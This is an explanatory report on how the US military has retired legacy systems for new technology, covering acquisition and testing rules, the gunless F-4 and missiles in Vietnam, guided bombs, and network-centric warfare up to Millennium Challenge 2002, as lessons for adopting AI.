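# What Past Military Technology Transformations Predict About Replacing Proven Systems with AI

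## How armed forces replace a working system, and how the replacement is tested

Armed forces constantly replace weapons, vehicles and working methods, and each time they must decide when it is safe to retire the old system for one that is expected to do the job better. The American services have decided this differently from one decade to the next. They sometimes kept the old system until ordinary troops had tried the new one, and sometimes reorganised around a technology before anyone had shown that it worked in war. They now face the same decision with artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon (the US defence department, now also called the Department of War) is adopting quickly.

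A legacy system is equipment, a unit or a human procedure already in service, whose performance is known from use. Divestment means retiring such a system, usually to free money or people for a new one. Early replacement is the risky form of divestment, in which the service retires the legacy system before its successor has passed realistic tests. Even if a legacy system looks dated, its crews know what breaks, in what weather, and how to work around it.

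Replacing a legacy capability with AI can mean replacing a weapon, a crew, a staff procedure or an analyst's judgement. Self-guiding drones may take over work that artillery used to do, and a ship that steers itself may replace one that needed a crew to steer it. AI may also take over the steps by which a headquarters turns reports into a list of targets, or an analyst's job of deciding what is in an image. A gun has range tables and a maintenance history, but headquarters seldom keep comparable records of how often their analysts are wrong, so nobody may know how good the old procedures and judgement were.

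### From concept to full production

An American replacement programme normally starts with a concept, in which a service describes something its forces cannot do and outlines a remedy. Congress has written the main decision points after the concept into Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces. Milestone A is the decision to start maturing the technology and reducing its risks, in practice through experiments and early prototypes. Milestone B is the decision to begin full engineering development, in which contractors turn the prototypes into a design that a factory can build. Once an official has approved Milestone B, contractors hire staff, the service plans years of budgets around the programme, and stopping becomes expensive.

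Title 10 lists fifteen factors that the official must confirm having considered before approving Milestone B. One is that engineers have demonstrated the technology in a "relevant environment". Another is that the programme is affordable, given the military's ability to do the same mission with alternative systems. Congress receives a written record of the decision within fifteen days. Until December 2024, a stricter rule required the official to certify a set of conditions. That rule allowed waivers for critical national security objectives, so the change is smaller than it looks. But the budget documents for a programme with a waiver had to include a prominent notice that it had not met the requirements, and Congress removed both the waiver and the notice requirement.

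Milestone B is still enforced. The Air Force's Sentinel missile, the planned successor to its land-based nuclear missiles, had to obtain the approval again after its cost rose by 81 per cent. In February 2026, a Naval Postgraduate School newsletter (2026) relayed a forecast that Sentinel would obtain it in the second half of the year.

Development is followed by a small production run, known in law as low-rate initial production, which gives testers equipment from the real production line. They then hold the operational test, in which ordinary troops use the equipment under conditions meant to resemble combat. A developer's test is narrower. It can establish that a radio reaches its specified range, but not whether a tired platoon in the rain can get its messages through.

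Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the rules for this stage in major weapon programmes. No operational test may start until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The contractor's employees may not help to run the test, and computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as one. The Director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the equipment is effective and suitable for combat. Full production must wait until Congress has that report. Another section requires realistic survivability or lethality tests before full production. Full fielding follows as the factory delivers the equipment and units train with it.

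The rules on operational testing govern only the production of the new system and do not require a test result before the old one is retired. The Pentagon may also put a new system into operational use before the full-production decision, in which case the Director need only report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Comparison with the legacy system is optional. A 2017 provision lets a service send Congress such a comparison if the data exist without further testing.

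### Who checks

The service that wants the new system is also the first to check it. The testing office, DOT&E, provides a second opinion. Congress created its role in 1983, and the Director must send the congressional committees the same report that the Secretary of Defense receives. The office was overseeing 173 systems in September 2025. Most qualify because of their cost, but a smaller programme can be added if Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it. AI software that would never count as a major weapon could therefore be included.

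According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office judged 89 of 167 systems operationally effective in the nine years before fiscal year 2025, meaning roughly that troops could carry out the mission with them. It judged 77 of 159 suitable, a rating that depends on reliability, safety and training. In fiscal year 2025 it judged 4 of 11 effective and 3 of 13 suitable, though such small numbers can vary a lot from year to year. In ten of its 28 evaluations that year, the office lacked the data for a full judgement. Common faults included immature software, poor reliability and poor network connections.

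A service that retires a legacy system before the operational test therefore accepts roughly even odds that the successor will not earn a clean rating. The danger is somewhat smaller than those odds suggest, because some of the systems that fell short were partially effective, engineers repair many of the faults a test exposes, and an imperfect new system may still be better than the old one. But the service can learn which of these applies only by running the test.

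The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, reviews Pentagon programmes from outside the department. Its auditors collect cost and schedule data, question programme offices and publish recommendations, but they cannot stop a programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the costliest programmes, reports that the average time to deliver a capability is more than twelve years and is expected to grow.

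Congress can stop a programme or forbid the Pentagon to stop one. In December 2025, after Pentagon leaders had considered ending the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft intended to succeed the ageing E-3 Sentry, Congress barred them from spending money on a shutdown and authorised $647 million more than the administration had requested. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, describes the vote in *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025) and welcomes it for sparing the military from relying on "hypothetical" space-based replacements. Legislators also protect older equipment. The House's draft of the same law, reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor, contained sections on a minimum number of A-10 attack aircraft and on preserving retired KC-10 tankers. Members of Congress have bases and factories to defend, so their resistance to a retirement is weak evidence that the old system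 is still needed.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers and auditors rate a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) from 1 to 9. According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 is basic research, laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, and at level 9 the technology has worked inside a product in its intended environment, such as a weeding robot in a vegetable field. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* lists all nine levels.

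| Level | What engineers have done | The weeding robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed a basic principle | Someone notices that weeds and lettuces reflect infrared light differently |
| 2 | Formulated a use for it | A sketch shows a camera steering a hoe |
| 3 | Proved the critical function | A computer sorts photographs of weeds and lettuces |
| 4 | Validated components in a laboratory | The camera picks out weeds in trays on a bench |
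| 5 | Validated the technology at laboratory scale | Camera and hoe work together over a bed of soil indoors |
| 6 | Tested a prototype in a relevant environment | A prototype weeds a flat, dry plot at a research farm |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in a realistic environment | A nearly final machine weeds a muddy commercial field |
| 8 | Tested the completed system | The production model passes its trials |
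| 9 | Operated the system in normal use | A grower has relied on it for a season |

Much of the argument between services and auditors concerns the step from technology readiness level 6 to level 7. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) treats a technology as mature at level 7, but the Army accepted level 6 in Future Combat Systems, the best-known failure among these transformations. At level 6, a prototype weeding robot, for example, has worked in a field its builders chose, but its form, fit and function still need work.

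David Walker, then head of GAO, told a House subcommittee that costs grew by an average of 35 per cent in programmes with immature technology and 5 per cent in programmes with mature technology, according to Nextgov's report *Walker*. Some of that gap may arise because programmes that start with unproven technology also tend to attempt harder things. The practice has continued in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's faster route for prototyping and fielding within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to require mature technologies at entry or develop the immature ones separately.

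A readiness level is also limited as evidence for retiring the old system. It rates one technology at a time, so the camera and the hoe can each be at level 7 even if the complete robot has never crossed a field. None of the nine levels involves comparing the robot with the farm workers it would replace.

The Pentagon is changing its rules for acquiring and testing systems. It replaced its process for setting requirements in January 2026 and amended its main acquisition instruction in April, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, its acquisition university. The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 calls for test plans that vary with the size and type of programme. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Testers who join a programme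 early can catch faults while they are cheap to fix, but reducing the separation may make the operational test, the only one the developer does not run, less independent.

### Why services retire systems early

A service has to fit its plans into the budget that Congress approves. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) warned that the Army's near-term and far-term needs were competing for the same funds. Retiring half of an old aircraft fleet saves much less than half of its cost, because the training school and the supply chain remain, so planners who need a large sum have reason to retire the whole type. People are also scarce, and a crew that keeps an old ship at sea cannot spend the same months learning a new one.

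Reformers who expect resistance also have a reason to make a change difficult to reverse, though this motive is harder to document. As long as the old unit exists, its officers, its suppliers and their allies in Congress can argue for going back. Once the crews have dispersed and the factory has closed the production line, opponents can no longer make that case, and the service has no fallback if later tests reveal problems with the successor.

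Retiring a system early can still make sense. With delivery times above twelve years, a service that waits for complete proof may spend a decade paying for equipment that enemies have learned to defeat. Splitting money between the old and new systems can also leave both underfunded. A service can also leave users of an old system without what they need, even if it never formally retires that system. In the 2000s the Army pursued an all-or-nothing plan for a new battlefield communications network, which, by Walker's account as reported by Nextgov, left a gap for soldiers who still depended on the older equipment. The Pentagon had to bypass its normal process to buy a stopgap for Iraq and Afghanistan.

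### Two kinds of failure, two kinds of error

New systems often disappoint in ways that a demonstration does not reveal. Some are brittle, meaning that they perform well in expected conditions but fail sharply outside them. For example, a car park might install a camera that reads number plates and opens the barrier, and it might work all summer. When snow covers the plates, every car is stuck, whereas the attendant whom the camera replaced would have wiped the snow off.

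Integration failure occurs when parts that work alone do not work together, or do not do so in time. Two trains may each run on time, but a traveller changing between them will miss the connection if the second leaves three minutes before the first arrives. Checking each train separately would not reveal the problem. The risk is acute in military networks because they join many sensors, vehicles and weapons whose makers test them separately.

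Either fault can lead to two errors by decision makers: promising too much for the new system and removing the old one too soon. Each can happen without the other. A service that promises too much but keeps the old system can spend billions on a programme that never works, then cancel it and go on using what it had, having lost money and years. Removing the old system too soon can cause harm even when the successor eventually does everything its sponsors promised. If the successor arrives five years late and the old system left on the original date, there is a five-year gap. Making both errors is worst, since the service then has neither system when it needs one.

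Four questions make the historical cases comparable.

- What did the sponsors of the new system promise? The answer has to come from what they said at the time, because sponsors tend to lower the claim once results come in.
- What did the service give up? This may be a weapon or a unit, but also armour, training time, or a human check on a machine's output.
- What evidence existed at the decision? A simulation, a developer's test and an operational test deserve very different weight, and results that arrived later do not count. A gamble that paid off was still a gamble.
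- What happened, in combat or in testing, and could the service bring the old system back when it needed to?

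## Missiles and guided bombs over Vietnam

The F-4 Phantom was the main American fighter of the Vietnam War. Its early models had no built-in gun because the Navy and the Air Force expected guided missiles to replace guns. During the war, the Air Force also began dropping bombs that steered themselves towards a spot of laser light, often from the same aircraft, but it kept carrying ordinary bombs. Both the missiles and the laser-guided bombs had serious faults at first. Crews could still drop ordinary bombs when they could not use the laser-guided ones, but they had nothing left to fire if their missiles failed at close range.

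### A fighter without a gun

The Navy ordered the F-4 to protect its fleet from bombers. In 1955 the designers still planned to arm it with guns and rockets, supplemented by a radar-guided missile called the Sparrow. Tests that August persuaded Navy engineers that missiles would intercept bombers better, and by 1957 they had removed the gun from the design (Fino, *All the Missiles Work*, 2015). The Navy first took the F-4's version of the Sparrow to sea in July 1958, a year after removing the gun.

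The engineers had good reasons to replace cannon with missiles against the enemy they had in mind. They expected Soviet bombers to fly high, in straight lines and without escorts, because fighters lacked the fuel to accompany them. Missiles weighed less than cannon, let crews attack without flying dangerously close and gave them less to do.

The Air Force meant to use the F-4C, its version of the F-4, for everything from ground attack to air combat. When it adopted the aircraft, it asked for seven changes, including softer tyres and a different refuelling socket, but did not ask for a gun. Colonel Richard Catledge, who argued for one, recalled that General William Momyer answered, "There will be a gun in the F-4 over my dead body." Many F-4 crews also saw no need for a gun.

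The F-4C entered service in November 1963, and a squadron in Florida evaluated it in August 1964. The squadron flew 17 of the 46 sorties scheduled for Sparrow missile shots and launched four missiles, but the scoring equipment failed on all four. The squadron launched no Sidewinders, the heat-seeking missiles the F-4 also carried. The evaluators still reported that the aircraft's air-to-air capability was "somewhat apparent".

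The services gave up air combat skills as well as the gun. In 1960 the Navy closed its Fleet Air Gunnery Unit, which had maintained expertise in fighter weapons. After two training accidents, the Air Force banned F-4 crews from practising the hard, slow turns used in dogfights.

### How the missiles worked and how the services tested them

To use a Sparrow, the crew pointed the fighter's radar at the target, and the missile used a receiver to steer towards the reflected energy. The crew had to keep the radar locked on for the whole flight, or the missile would veer off course. Low-flying targets were hard to lock on to because the ground also reflected the beam. After the crew found a target, it took about five seconds for the radar to settle and the missile to leave the aircraft.

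The Sidewinder needed no radar because its sensor followed the heat of the target's jet exhaust. But the early model could detect that heat only from within a cone about 30 degrees wide behind the target, and it would not guide if the pilot launched it while turning at more than 2 g. An enemy who turned hard could leave the cone before launch or evade a missile already in flight.

Both missiles also had a minimum range of about 3,000 feet, so that their fuses would not react to the aircraft that had launched them. Aircraft guns were effective up to roughly that distance. A fighter with both weapons could therefore attack at almost any distance, while the F-4 could not hit a target less than about 3,000 feet ahead of it.

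Few of these limits mattered in the pre-war tests. Almost all the targets were drones flying high and straight, many modified to give a stronger radar reflection, according to Angevine's *Adapting to Disruption* (2020). Technicians stored and handled the test missiles with care, and the testers blamed failures on poor maintenance or a badly run test instead of the design. Developers' tests produced kill rates of 80 to 90 per cent. The operational tests did not represent the enemy the services would fight over Vietnam, and led them to expect hits from 71 per cent of Sparrows and 65 per cent of Sidewinders (Fino gives 68 per cent for Sidewinders).

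### What the missiles did in combat

From 1965 the F-4 met Soviet-built MiG fighters, which were smaller and turned more tightly. The table combines figures from Angevine and Fino.

| Missile | Period | Firings | Kills | Kills per firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, early models | 1965–68 | about 330 | about 27 | 8% |
| Sparrow, "dogfight" model | 1968–73 | 281 | 34 | 12% |
| Sidewinder, original model (AIM-9B) | 1965–68 | not given | not given | about 15% |
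| Falcon (Air Force) | 1967–68 | 49 attempts | 5 | 10% |
| Sidewinder, Navy model (AIM-9G) | 1972 | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Sidewinder, Air Force model (AIM-9J) | 1972 | 31 attempts | 4 | 13% |

The forecasts were for hits, but the table lists kills, so the comparison slightly understates the missiles' performance. Crews also fired some missiles with little hope of a hit, to make a MiG break off its attack. Neither comes close to explaining the fall from 71 per cent to 8 per cent.

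The rules of engagement took away much of the Sparrow's advantage. Many American aircraft were in the air and the F-4 could not reliably tell friend from foe electronically, so crews usually had to identify a target by eye before firing. In the Air Force F-4's first successful fight, on 10 July 1965, the crews detected the MiGs by radar at 33 miles, but by the time they could recognise them they were too close to use the Sparrow. They fired eight Sidewinders and shot down two MiGs. The risk of firing on friendly aircraft was real. In a fight in May 1967, an F-4 pilot briefly mistook the American bombers he was escorting for MiGs.

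Once pilots could see each other's aircraft, they were close enough to start turning. North Vietnamese pilots learned to circle tightly at low altitude, where the Sparrow's radar worked badly and the Sidewinder's firing cone was hard to reach.

The heat and humidity of Southeast Asia also turned the compound sealing each F-4's 600 or so electrical connectors to sticky gum. Mechanics eventually had to replace all the connectors, which took about 2,000 working hours per aircraft. In the spring of 1966, a team of specialists reviewing the Sparrow's record could not explain why four of the missiles had missed under ideal conditions.

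### The Ault report

In 1968 the Navy's chief ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why its pilots were shooting down so few MiGs. The resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) covered almost 600 missiles that the Navy and Air Force had fired in combat since June 1965. It estimated that future crews could expect about one kill for every ten attempts to fire.

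Ault's team divided a Sparrow shot into steps and estimated the chance of success at each one for missiles new from the factory, for fleet firings in the United States, and for combat. Multiplying the estimates in a column gives the chance that the whole shot succeeds.

| Step | New missiles | Fleet, in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
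| Crew shoots correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuse works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The missile lost more than half of its performance before it left the United States. The radar and missile worked together about half as often in the fleet as when new, and only slightly less often in combat than in the fleet. The further losses in combat came mainly from crew errors and motors that did not fire. If the steps are independent of one another, crews shooting as well in combat as on the training range would have raised the combat figure from 13 to about 18 per cent. Radars and missiles working as well as new ones would instead have raised it to about 27 per cent.

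The team found causes all along the supply chain. Ships lacked adequate equipment for handling and loading the Sparrow, and its containers protected it poorly. Naval Air Systems Command said, "Missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs." A faulty missile took about nine months to return to a carrier's stocks, and some squadrons deployed with aircraft that had never fired a missile. The motor failures came mostly from adapting a missile built for rail launch to a launcher that ejected it downwards.

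Ault's team named the design as a primary reason for the poor results, since engineers had optimised the missiles for use against large bombers that did not manoeuvre, but it judged that unreliability and poor maintenance contributed more. It wanted the Navy to freeze the designs and concentrate on making the missiles reliable. It also wanted a school for fighter crews, because even experienced pilots on an instrumented range had taken about half their simulated shots from positions where the missile could not have hit.

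### Which remedies worked

The Navy opened that school, now known as Top Gun, in late 1968. Students flew against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, and more than 200 had trained there by mid-1972. The Navy also gave the Sidewinder a cooled, more sensitive heat sensor. It never put a gun on its F-4s, partly because a gun pod would have replaced a fuel tank.

The Air Force treated the problem as mainly technical, and its first replacement missile made matters worse. In 1967 it deployed the F-4D, a new model wired to carry the Air Force's own heat-seeking missile, the Falcon, instead of the Navy's Sidewinder. The Falcon had only enough coolant for two minutes, so a pilot who switched it on too early in a fight was left with a useless missile, and one who waited might lose the shot. It also had to hit the target to explode. Within three months commanders decided to return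 to the Sidewinder, and mechanics had to rewire the aircraft to carry it. The Falcon was another early replacement in a programme already suffering from one.

Officers of an Air Force wing at Da Nang in South Vietnam brought the gun back to air combat by trying an external gun pod, developed for attacking ground targets, against MiGs. The F-4C had no gunsight that could calculate how far to aim ahead of a moving target, so pilots aimed well in front and let the enemy fly through the bullets. On 14 May 1967, one flight of four F-4s fired five missiles, all duds, and shot down two MiGs with guns. Pilots scored four kills in the pod's first eight uses. The F-4E, with an internal gun, reached the theatre in November 1968.

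American bombing of North Vietnam stopped that autumn and resumed on a large scale in 1972, so results before and after the halt can be compared. In the last 13 months of the earlier campaign, the Navy shot down nine MiGs and lost six aircraft. From January 1972 to January 1973, its F-4s shot down 24 and lost two. The Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24, a ratio of 2 to 1, slightly worse than the two services' combined ratio of 2.1 to 1 before the halt.

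The Navy's F-4s had no gun, so the gun cannot explain the Navy's improvement. It also did not give the Air Force a better kill ratio in 1972. By Fino's count, gunfire accounted for 40 of the Air Force's 137 MiG kills in the war. F-4Es scored five of those with their internal gun. F-4s carrying gun pods scored ten and shared an eleventh with another aircraft. The F-105, a bomber that had kept its gun, scored most of the rest.

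F-4 crews missed opportunities because they had no gun. An analysis of 29 fights with MiGs found that they had a chance to use one in 23. But the missing gun probably led to fewer deaths than this suggests. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, an Air Force summary of a wartime study, notes that crews who were shot down rarely saw their attacker, and a gun is no help against an unseen enemy. MiGs also accounted for only four of the 69 F-4Cs that the Air Force lost in the first 18 months of combat.

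Better maintenance does not explain much either, at least for the Sparrow. When the air war resumed, two-thirds of the Sparrows the services fired still malfunctioned, and the improved "dogfight" model succeeded only 12 per cent of the time.

Training is a stronger explanation for the Navy's success, but its effect cannot be separated from the missile's in the record, because the better-trained crews also had the better weapon. Angevine considers training the key difference, and Air Force crews interviewed after the war also ranked the Navy's training programme first. But Top Gun instructors told their students to prefer the Sidewinder to the Sparrow, and the Navy's latest Sidewinder was by then an excellent missile, with 46 kills per hundred firings. Sidewinders made 23 of the Navy's 24 kills.

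The Navy's 1972 kill ratio of 12 to 1 also comes from only 26 decisive combats, and two more losses would have halved it. Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* puts the ratio at 6 to 1. HistoryNet, which rejects the popular story of Top Gun, notes that the Korean War ratio against which people judge Vietnam came from nearly 900 decisive combats.

Warning of an attack may have mattered as much as training. In the summer of 1972 the Air Force opened a centre in Thailand, called Teaball, that combined radar tracks with intercepted North Vietnamese radio traffic and told American pilots where the MiGs were. The Air Force's kill ratio then rose to almost 4 to 1. It lost six more aircraft to MiGs, at least three of them while Teaball was out of order. *The Phantom Menace* (Hankins, 2013) ranks Teaball above Top Gun as a cause of the improvement. The Navy had used ship-based radar for the same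 purpose throughout, so the rise in its ratio after 1968 owes less to warning and more to crews and missiles.

### Guidance kits for ordinary bombs

The Air Force began combat trials of laser-guided bombs in 1968. Each was an ordinary bomb fitted with a kit of a light sensor and movable fins. One crew shone a laser at the target, the sensor detected the direction of the reflected light, and the fins steered the bomb towards it. The aircraft, bomb racks and bomb factories did not change.

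The best-known test was the Thanh Hoa bridge, a heavily built road and rail crossing south of Hanoi. By the usual count, American forces had flown about 870 sorties against it since 1965 and lost 11 aircraft without bringing it down. On 27 April 1972, F-4s arrived with laser-guided bombs, but cloud over the bridge blocked the laser light, so the crews used television-guided bombs, which damaged it. On 13 May, 14 F-4s returned in clear weather with laser-guided and ordinary bombs and knocked the western span off its support.

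The ratio of 870 sorties to 14 exaggerates the laser's contribution. The guided bombs weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, while most of the bombs in the first raids weighed 750, and the bridge had already taken years of damage. The North Vietnamese also repaired it, so American aircraft had to come back. Even with generous allowance for all this, accuracy made a large difference, and the cloud in April delayed the Air Force by only 16 days.

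By the 1991 Gulf War, officials and manufacturers were claiming that one bomb was enough to destroy one target. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared such claims with the records and found some of them overstated. Aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target that analysts judged destroyed. The Pentagon had said that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets with 80 per cent of its bombs, but GAO could support only between 41 and 60 per cent. Cloud, smoke and humidity had interfered with the sensors. GAO's own evidence was incomplete because damage reports were missing for many targets. Even a hit rate of 41 per cent was far higher than unguided bombing could achieve. The exaggeration did limited harm during the war, since about nine in ten of the bombs and missiles that aircraft used were unguided and the air forces had plenty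 of them.

The next guidance kit, the Joint Direct Attack Munition, could be used through cloud. First used in combat in 1999, it is a tail section that fits existing bombs and steers them to a set of coordinates using satellite signals and motion sensors. Its new weakness was that wrong coordinates would send the bomb to the wrong place. In May 1999, such bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners had supplied the wrong location for another building. At each stage, the services added guidance to a weapon they already trusted, so they still had usable bombs if a kit performed poorly.

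### Missiles after Vietnam

Air-to-air missiles eventually did what their sponsors had promised. Guns accounted for 65 per cent of air-to-air kills worldwide from 1965 to 1969 and for 5 per cent from 1990 to 2002, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, as quoted in CSBA's *Syria conflict*. CSBA's *Trends in Air to Air Combat* describes the think tank's database of 1,467 confirmed victories since 1965, which its researchers checked against official records where they could. The later percentage comes from only a few dozen kills, most of them in the one-sided Gulf War, but the shift away from guns is hard to dispute.

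The engineers who removed the gun in 1957 had therefore correctly predicted the direction of air combat but expected the change too soon. If they had kept the gun, the F-4 would have carried some extra weight until the missiles improved. The Air Force could reverse the decision only because it had finished developing a suitable cannon for other aircraft before it stopped work on fighter guns in 1957. Even so, five years passed between the F-4C's entry into service and the F-4E's arrival in Southeast Asia, and by mid-1971 only 72 F-4Es were there.

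## Network-centric warfare and its test in Iraq in 2003

In the 1990s a group of American officers and officials believed that armed forces could gain more from connecting their sensors, headquarters and weapons than from improving each one separately. They called this network-centric warfare, the idea that linking dispersed forces by data networks multiplies their combat power. The Pentagon adopted it when only a few parts had been tested, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was its first large trial.

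### From networks to combat power

In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996), Admiral William Owens, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, described an early version of network-centric warfare. He sorted military technology into sensors, command systems that turn sensor data into orders, and precision weapons. The Pentagon planned and bought these separately, but Owens expected a shared network to make them work as one "system of systems". Commanders would see the battlefield, match the right unit to each target, learn the result and act again before the enemy responded. Owens hoped the United States could then manage without the large forces of the Cold War. He wrote that the real debate was about which programmes and forces should lose money to pay for the change.

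Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a civilian adviser in the Pentagon, popularized the term "network-centric warfare" in a January 1998 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. DMZ Hawaii's *The Critical Networks Are Social* says they modeled the idea on the retailer Wal-Mart. Wal-Mart sent sales data straight from its tills to its suppliers, who could restock the shelves without waiting for an order from head office. Garstka then developed the theory with Alberts and Stein in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), which defined it as a way of generating combat power "by networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters". Proponents later reduced it to a chain of four claims.

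1. Networking improves information sharing. A ship that used to keep its radar picture to itself now sends it to every other ship.
2. Sharing improves the information and everyone's awareness of the situation. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) gives the example of a radar that measures distance well but direction poorly, so that the target could be anywhere in a long, thin ellipse. A second radar looking from another angle produces a different ellipse, and the target must lie in the small area where they cross.
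3. Awareness speeds up decisions. It also allows units to "self-synchronise", or coordinate with one another without waiting for orders from above.
4. Faster, better-coordinated action greatly increases combat power. In the most ambitious version, the enemy runs out of options and gives up.

Engineers can measure the first two steps on a test range, but the last two depend on how people use the information and how the enemy reacts. For example, a headquarters may spot an armoured column an hour earlier but lose that hour to disagreement over whose it is.

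Alberts and colleagues, who sponsored the theory, called it "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality" and described the evidence as scattered. They admitted that nobody knew whether it would make American forces less vulnerable. The National Research Council found in 2000 that the Navy lacked the measures to tell whether networking improved most of its missions. The services adopted the concept anyway. The Army's Future Combat Systems and the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship both depended on it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Network Centric Operations* describes it as the cornerstone of military transformation.

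### The square of the members

Part of the theory's appeal came from Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb in the computer industry named after the engineer Robert Metcalfe. It states that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its users. The reasoning is that each new user can connect to everyone already there, so a network of n users contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs.

| Users | Possible pairs |
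|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 190 |
| 100 | 4,950 |

Doubling a network from 10 to 20 members roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Alberts and colleagues applied Metcalfe's law to military operations, contrasting a force whose power grows in proportion to its size with a networked force whose power grows with the square of its size.

The arithmetic of Metcalfe's law is right, but it counts only possible links. Twenty tanks with 190 possible links still have twenty guns, and a crew under fire can attend to only a few messages. Giffin and Reid (2003) point out in *A Woven Web of Guesses* that the law was about how useful it is to join a network. It helps explain why buyers of video recorders chose the format that most other people had. It does not measure the value of any exchange between two members, so it gives no estimate of combat power.

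Metcalfe's law also fails for large networks, because congestion grows and users have more trouble finding what they need. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* observes that an American's telephone would hardly become more valuable if everyone in China and India suddenly acquired one. Metcalfe himself said that the law might be optimistic for very large networks. Similarly, a tank platoon gains much more from a link to the platoon on its flank than from a link to one 200 kilometres away.

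None of this refutes the theory, since two radars still locate a target better than one. But the size of the gain has to be measured in trials rather than derived from the square law.

### The F-15 trials

The Air Force ran the best trial in the mid-1990s at the request of Congress. It compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radios with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that displays the positions of other aircraft on a cockpit screen. Crews flew more than 12,000 sorties during regular training. The fights ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen. A radar aircraft directed the F-15s in every fight. The opposing aircraft had only voice radios, and their capability stayed the same throughout. RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) gives the average number of enemy aircraft "shot down" for each F-15 lost.

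| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

For every 100 opponents shot down in daylight, the F-15s without the data link lost about 32 aircraft and those with it about 12.

The difference in capacity between the two kinds of radio makes the result plausible. A controller speaking by radio could pass on about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. In a fight involving four F-15s, four opponents and a radar aircraft, reading out all nine positions once would take half a minute. RAND's analysts treated a spoken position as useless after about ten seconds, because a jet has moved too far by then. Link 16 had 128 time slots a second, each of which could carry one aircraft's position. Pilots told the analysts that they no longer had to build a picture of the fight in their heads. Wingmen, who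 normally spent most of their time guarding the leader, could also attack.

The trial was large and compared the new equipment directly with the old, which the law on operational testing does not require, but it was much weaker as evidence for the whole chain. Nobody had recorded how the pilots made decisions, so RAND relied on formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others. Its analysts gave the Link 16 group a perfect score for decision-making because they judged that the link supported four useful tactics, and they acknowledged that they had no data on actual decisions to support the score. Garstka, one of the theory's authors, monitored the project for the Pentagon office that paid for it. The explanation for the kill ratios depends on RAND's work, but the ratios themselves came from the Air Force.

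Air combat also suits a data link unusually well because it involves a few aircraft in open sky, and radar can detect nearly all of them. Infantry in a town can hide from most sensors, and a soldier with a rifle may look like a farmer.

The F-15s in the trial added the link without giving up their voice radios, radars or missiles, just as the bombers over Vietnam had kept ordinary bombs alongside laser-guided ones. The Air Force later fitted Link 16 to more than 600 F-15s, according to Petersante's *Fighters benefit from Link 16*.

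### Early objections

Thomas Barnett, a professor at the Naval War College, published a list of network-centric warfare's "seven deadly sins" with the U.S. Naval Institute in 1999. He thought that no likely enemy would be advanced enough to justify network-centric warfare, and that American forces would spend most of their time on peacekeeping and messy internal conflicts. He argued that in such missions they would be more useful setting up information networks for the many agencies involved than destroying an enemy's. He also thought that the Navy was buying a few very expensive ships when a robust network needs many cheap ones, so that losing one does not matter much.

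Barnett's objection to speed concerned the third step of the chain. Commanders who receive information faster may feel obliged to act faster, and start reacting to events that their own previous moves caused. If they have destroyed an enemy's communications, the enemy may fail to respond to a warning because it never received it. Barnett wanted commanders to use the time they gained to think. The F-15 pilots' accounts are compatible with this, since they said the link freed time to weigh their options.

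Barnett also warned of information overload. He feared that the shared map would tempt senior officers to control everything on it. Armed Forces Journal's *The NCW illusion* later similarly complained that enthusiasts had come to see interference from the top in tactical matters as a virtue.

Other critics rejected the comparison with business altogether. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes objected that Cebrowski and Garstka had relied on business studies to predict how networks would dominate war. A supplier wants Wal-Mart's data to be correct, but an enemy will try to corrupt, jam or avoid the network. Owens had already accepted that a system whose parts strengthen one another can fail catastrophically if someone corrupts a central part, but he expected spare connections to let the American system "gracefully degrade".

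### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed new methods for all the services, held an exercise in which an opponent could try to get around the network. Millennium Challenge combined live troops with computer simulations, involved 13,500 service members and, according to the National Security Archive (2024), cost $250 million. Its scenario was a war in the Gulf in 2007. The American side, Blue, tested several new concepts, including a database that treated the enemy as a system of systems. General William Kernan, the command's head, promised beforehand that the exercise would be "free play" and that the opposing force could win, in remarks quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

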